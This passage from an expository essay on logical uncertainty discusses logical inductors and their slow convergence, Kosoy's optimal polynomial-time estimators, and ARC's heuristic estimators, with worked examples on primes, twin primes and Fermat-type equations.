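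Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* studies computable learners that try to predict a stream of bits. Bayesian learners can predict every class of streams that some other computable learner can, but in general they can't become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they see. Belot thinks it matters whether a learner is merely right or also becomes as confident as possible. A logical inductor becomes confident of each instance of a true Π1 sentence, but in general it can't become highly confident of the sentence itself.

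Mathematicians also want to know how much to believe a conjecture, not just its instances. In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield called this question one of the most interesting parts of the subject. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus on whether it was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that implied it. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them of both, though that evidence did not bear directly on the Poincaré conjecture.

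Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that a logical inductor does learn from one kind of analogy. If two quickly computable sequences of hard sentences are usually true or false together, the inductor's prices for one will come to follow its prices for the other, except where it has better information. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies come in such matched sequences. For a single conjecture that PA leaves undecided, the theorems provide little more than the bounds on P(φ), which allow almost any value between 0 and 1.

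So the finite form covers decisions with deadlines, at least for Π1 and Π2 sentences, but it doesn't determine what a mathematician should think of an unproved law.

### Guarantees about the long run

Even a decision with a deadline has to be made on some actual day, and the theorems about deadlines don't say how large n must be. Suppose that the proof of φₙ arrives on day 2ⁿ and the inductor wrongly keeps the price of φₙ at 90 cents. The trader that holds one share at a time proceeds as follows:

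| Bet | Day of purchase | Day the proof arrives | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | $0.20 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | $0.30 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | $0.40 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | $0.50 |

The number of the last day has 19,729 digits, and by then the trader has made only 50 cents. The algorithm may let a trader far down its list gain an astronomical sum before the prices have to change. With f(n) = Ack(n, n), the waits in the theorem about halting are even longer. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy and that cleverer ones could profit sooner, but they don't say how much sooner.

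Mercier and colleagues rejected limit-computable probabilities because nothing bounds how fast they converge. They ended by asking for a computable probability function that learns logically, and suggested allowing "impossible worlds", which need not be consistent. A logical inductor comes close to this description. A program can compute each day's prices, and many of the worlds that count as plausible on a given day contradict PA. A reasoner can act on today's price without knowing the limit, which answers the complaint that nobody can obtain the probabilities, but there is still no bound on how fast the prices converge.

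Philosophers have had a similar argument about Bayesian learning. The standard theorems, like Gaifman and Snir's, guarantee success with probability 1 according to the reasoner's own prior. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) discusses Belot's charge that this makes Bayesians arrogant, because they are sure of success even when they are bound to fail on a topologically typical collection of data streams. Zaffora Blando identifies several classes of problems in which convergence is also topologically typical.

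Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, answer sceptics by describing exactly when convergence is guaranteed. For a reasoner with a computable prior, it is guaranteed when the data stream is algorithmically random, meaning that it passes every suitable algorithmic test for being typical of the prior.

Belot's charge doesn't apply to the theorems about logical inductors, because they hold without the qualification "with probability 1". They are true of every logical inductor over PA, whatever probability it assigns to its own success, though the convergence they guarantee can be slow.

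*Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) concerns a stronger kind of convergence, which comes closer to bounding how long convergence takes. Beliefs converge almost uniformly if, after we set aside data streams with an arbitrarily small total probability, one sample size is enough to reach any given accuracy on all the rest. The paper gives a prior under which beliefs converge with probability 1 but not almost uniformly, and so corrects an earlier attempt to characterise this property.

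Logical inductors have a counterpart of the stronger property. Suppose we draw sentences at random, favoring short ones. There is a day after which we have less than a 1% chance of drawing a theorem that the inductor prices below 99 cents on any later day. The same is true for any smaller positive chance and any higher price below $1.

However, for a logical inductor over PA, no program can compute the day for every choice of δ and price. If one could, we could take any sentence φ and set δ equal to the chance of drawing φ. If φ were a theorem, it could not be among the exceptions, because it alone would use up the whole allowance. The program would therefore give a deadline for the price of every theorem, which no program can do. By contrast, a statistician estimating the bias of a coin can use a formula to calculate a large enough sample size.

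## Judging estimates without probabilities for every sentence

A predictor that covers every sentence of arithmetic has to assign a probability to Con(PA), which is where the problems with Gaifman's condition begin. Two research programmes aim to define what makes an estimate of a mathematical fact good, without requiring a probability for every sentence.

### Squared error over random questions

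*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016) begins with a bet. A car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend who is no better at mental arithmetic than you bets you ten to one that the number is composite. By the prime number theorem, about 6.3% of numbers of this size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and it is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4, bringing it to about 24%. You break even if the chance is one in eleven, or about 9%, so the bet is worth taking. You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099, but the estimate was still sensible.

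To say what makes it sensible, Kosoy draws the question at random. For each size k there is a distribution over questions of that size. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that runs in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every rival Q under the same time limit,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over the random question and ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/kᵈ for every d.

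Under squared error, an estimator scores best on average by giving honest probabilities. Suppose it cannot tell the questions in some set apart, and the answer is yes for a fraction p of them. If it gives yes a probability of q on every question, its average squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p.

### Improving a biased estimator

Suppose we draw numbers near 7.6 million at random and give each one a probability of 0.063 of being prime. That probability is right on average, but too low for numbers with no small divisors and too high for the others. We can correct some of this bias with each divisor we check.

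| Divisors checked | Share of numbers that pass | Estimate for those that pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.063 | 0.0591 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.126 | 0.0551 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 0.189 | 0.0512 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 4/15 | 0.237 | 0.0482 |

In general, suppose a quick test picks out a share α of the questions, and the estimates for these are too low by b on average. Adding b to each of these estimates reduces the average squared error over all the questions by α × b². In the first row, the estimate is too low by 0.174 for the 4/15 of numbers that would pass all three checks. Correcting this reduces the error by 0.008, and lowering the estimate to 0 for the other numbers reduces it by another 0.003.

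If P is optimal, no correction of this kind can save more than ε(k), so b is at most √(ε(k)/α). Calibration follows when we let the test be "P's own estimate is between 0.7 and 0.8". Among the questions that pass, the share with the answer yes must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, give or take √(ε(k)/α). The margin is wide only if P rarely gives such estimates. (The right correction may differ from one k to the next, so Kosoy's proof lets programs look up a short hint for each k, known as advice.)

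Primality is a poor example because a polynomial-time program can test it, so an optimal estimator has to get nearly every large number right. Cryptography provides a better one, assuming there are one-to-one functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Take such a function g, pick two random strings of bits x and y, and reveal only g(x) and y. The question is whether x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of places. No efficient program does noticeably better than guessing, and Kosoy proves that answering 1/2 every time is optimal.

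### When an optimal estimator exists

Some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose there is only one question of each size, and compare P with two rivals, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. For each size k, one of these rivals has no error, so P's error must be negligible for P to be optimal. If no efficient program can work out the answers, no estimator meets the definition.

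The Benford test has one sentence for each n and treats 0.301 as the right answer. Under Kosoy's definition, 0.301 does worse than "always 0" whenever the first digit is not a 1. This is because the probabilities in that definition come from drawing a question at random, and the draw isn't random when there is only one question of each size.

Kosoy proves two general existence theorems, using a looser tolerance than "negligible". If programs may use advice whose length grows logarithmically, every problem has an optimal estimator, because the advice can be the best program of that length, though there may be no way to compute this advice.

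The other theorem needs no advice if an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers. For example, we can pick two random primes, multiply them, and ask whether the smaller one ends in a 3. Whoever picked the primes knows the answer, though someone who sees only the product may not. The estimator generates many practice questions this way, runs every short program on them, and uses the program with the smallest squared error to answer the real question.

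### Drawing universal claims at random

Kosoy sets aside sentences such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" (a perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors). A bet on this sentence might never be settled, unlike a bet on the number plate, which takes a known amount of time to settle. The definition also would not help with a single claim, because one of the two constant answers, "always 0" or "always 1", is exactly right.

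But one could draw universal claims at random, say from all the Π1 sentences with k symbols. The theorem about advice covers this case because it puts no limit on how hard the answers are to find. An optimal estimator's estimate for a claim is roughly the fraction of true claims among those that an efficient program cannot distinguish from it. Checking instances matters only insofar as it helps distinguish claims, and the estimate for a claim need not relate to the estimates for its instances in the way Gaifman's condition requires. If the time limit grows while k stays fixed, the estimates approach the truth, but this is because the advice eventually has room for a table of all the answers, not because the estimator learns from instances.

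One objection is that the answer depends on the distribution. We can treat the number on the plate as a random seven-digit number or as a number that a friend chose to bet on, and the share of primes may differ between the two. Kosoy shows that this dependence is weaker than it seems. An estimator that is optimal for one distribution stays optimal on any part of it that an efficient program can recognise, but the tolerance grows in proportion to how rare that part is. For a single number among millions, the tolerance is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. We can therefore use the theory to choose a method for answering such questions, but not to show that 24% is the right probability for 7614829.

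### Presuming independence

The second programme starts from stated arguments, so it can handle a single claim. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want to make precise a rule that number theorists routinely use. When they know nothing about how two events are related, number theorists estimate the probability of both by multiplying the individual probabilities, and they revise the estimate if they later notice a relation.

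A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If we presume that x and x + 2 are independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln x)², and summing this over all x below a million gives an estimate of 6,247 twin prime pairs. We then correct for the ways the two numbers are related. If x is odd, so is x + 2, so both are odd with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. Independence would give a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that 3 divides neither number, but this happens only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, so the true chance is 1/3 and we multiply by 3/4. Larger primes give similar corrections.

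| Relation taken into account | Factor | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 6,247 |
| division by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| division by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| division by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| division by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| division by all larger primes | 0.966 | 8,248 |

The actual number is 8,169. As the range grows, the expected number of pairs grows without limit. If we also assume that different pairs are independent, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1.

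This probability 1 is strange because the first line of the argument works equally well for x and x + 1, yet one of those two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues say that the figure accounts only for chance, given the relations noticed so far, and not for the possibility that somebody will notice another one.

A heuristic estimator would be a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns an estimate. It would resemble a proof-checker, except that it would always give a best guess. Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

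1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. Any proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative.
4. Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
6. If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

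The fourth and sixth are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "relates". Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six.

One of the first, simple test cases is a circuit that takes three random bits and feeds two AND gates into a gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. If we presume independence throughout, each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4, and the circuit outputs 1 with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. The true probability is 2/8, because the AND gates share an input.

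An estimator can improve by tracking correlations, but there are too many to track them all, and assuming that the rest are zero can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a correlation of 0.9 with both X and Z. If we assume that X and Z are uncorrelated, the estimate of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, and a square cannot be negative. A better guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. But Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient fix for relations among many variables. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 discards what the estimator computed, and the simple version of this fix violates the second property.

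A new argument is not required to improve the estimate, because even a valid argument can make it worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore push the estimate away from the truth, much as a troll manipulates probabilities by choosing which theorems to prove.

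### Counting expected counterexamples

To estimate a universal claim, we can add up the chances of a counterexample. Fermat's last theorem for fourth powers says that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Fix a, and consider only b up to a. Between a⁴ and 2a⁴ there are a numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ and about 0.19a fourth powers. If we presume that the two kinds of number are unrelated, the expected number of matches is about

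a × 0.19a / a⁴ = 0.19/a².

Christiano and colleagues compute this sum using whole numbers of fourth powers and get a 2.8% chance that any solution exists, so the theorem starts with a probability of about 97%. Checking cases removes terms from the sum. The terms beyond a = 1,000 add up to about 0.0002, so someone who has checked the first thousand values of a can be about 99.98% confident in the theorem.

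This agrees with Gaifman's condition, because the estimate for the universal claim is the product of the chances that it survives each case, and that product is the limit of the estimates for the first n cases together. This approach also determines how much a thousand checked cases support the claim, which the condition does not.

For a³ + b³ = c³, the terms shrink only like 0.26/a, so their sum is infinite and the estimate is that a solution exists with probability 1. The expected number of solutions with numbers up to a million is about three. There are none, which had a chance of about 5%, but the estimate stays at 1 because removing a million terms from an infinite sum leaves an infinite sum. In fact the equation has no solutions. A new argument changes the estimate. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller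 one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are no solutions of any size.

Before that argument, the estimator, like a reasoner with Laplace's prior for black ravens, satisfied Gaifman's condition but could not learn the law from instances. Christiano and colleagues accept this. They want an estimator that derives its guesses from the structure of the problem, and they leave generalising from examples to other methods. A logical inductor, by contrast, could learn to trust heuristic arguments after seeing them succeed, but it would not automatically recognise a good new one.

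Sometimes a statement's structure is a better guide than the cases checked so far. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive integers. The expected number of solutions is infinite, though they should be very sparse. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481. Someone who generalised from checking every d up to 400,000 would have been wrongly confident in the conjecture.

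Consistency sentences are harder to estimate. There are infinitely many possible proofs from the axioms of set theory, and if each had its own small chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. So the default estimate for a consistency sentence may well be 0, whereas Gaifman's condition requires 1 if the axioms are consistent. Christiano and colleagues sketch two arguments that might raise the estimate, one based on how the axioms build larger and larger sets, but they think it is too early to judge either argument.

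They hope for a property they call soundness, which is weaker than Gaifman inductivity. It requires that, for every true sentence, some argument can always raise the estimate back above a positive level. Non-dogmatic predictors meet this trivially. Soundness would be remarkable in an estimator that used only structural arguments, because it would mean that no universal claim is true by sheer coincidence.

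### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

All of this still relies on human judgement about which relations to take into account. Someone who can pick any fact about the primes, and treat the primes as random in every other respect, can reach whatever conclusion they like. Stricter requirements can narrow the search for an estimator. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

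Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With nothing computed, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. The true sum is 78. Before seeing any of the proofs, the estimator should expect its later estimates to average 90, since otherwise it should already have changed its mind. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given the arguments Π, and Π′ is a part of Π, the requirement is

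G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator could satisfy this by treating expressions about itself as a special case, without estimating anything well. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider an outside test, which requires the errors to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors over some distribution of expressions. This test is close to Kosoy's standard and brings back the problem of choosing a distribution. It can also be computationally hard to meet. For the expected product of several correlated normal variables, they prove that computing an accurate estimator of even a simple linear form is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but they left the general case open.

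The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit behind both papers, now works on formal explanations of how neural networks behave. Since 2025 it has aimed to estimate properties of a network's outputs more efficiently than random sampling does, a more concrete goal than building a general estimator. The gain could be large for rare events, because distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples.
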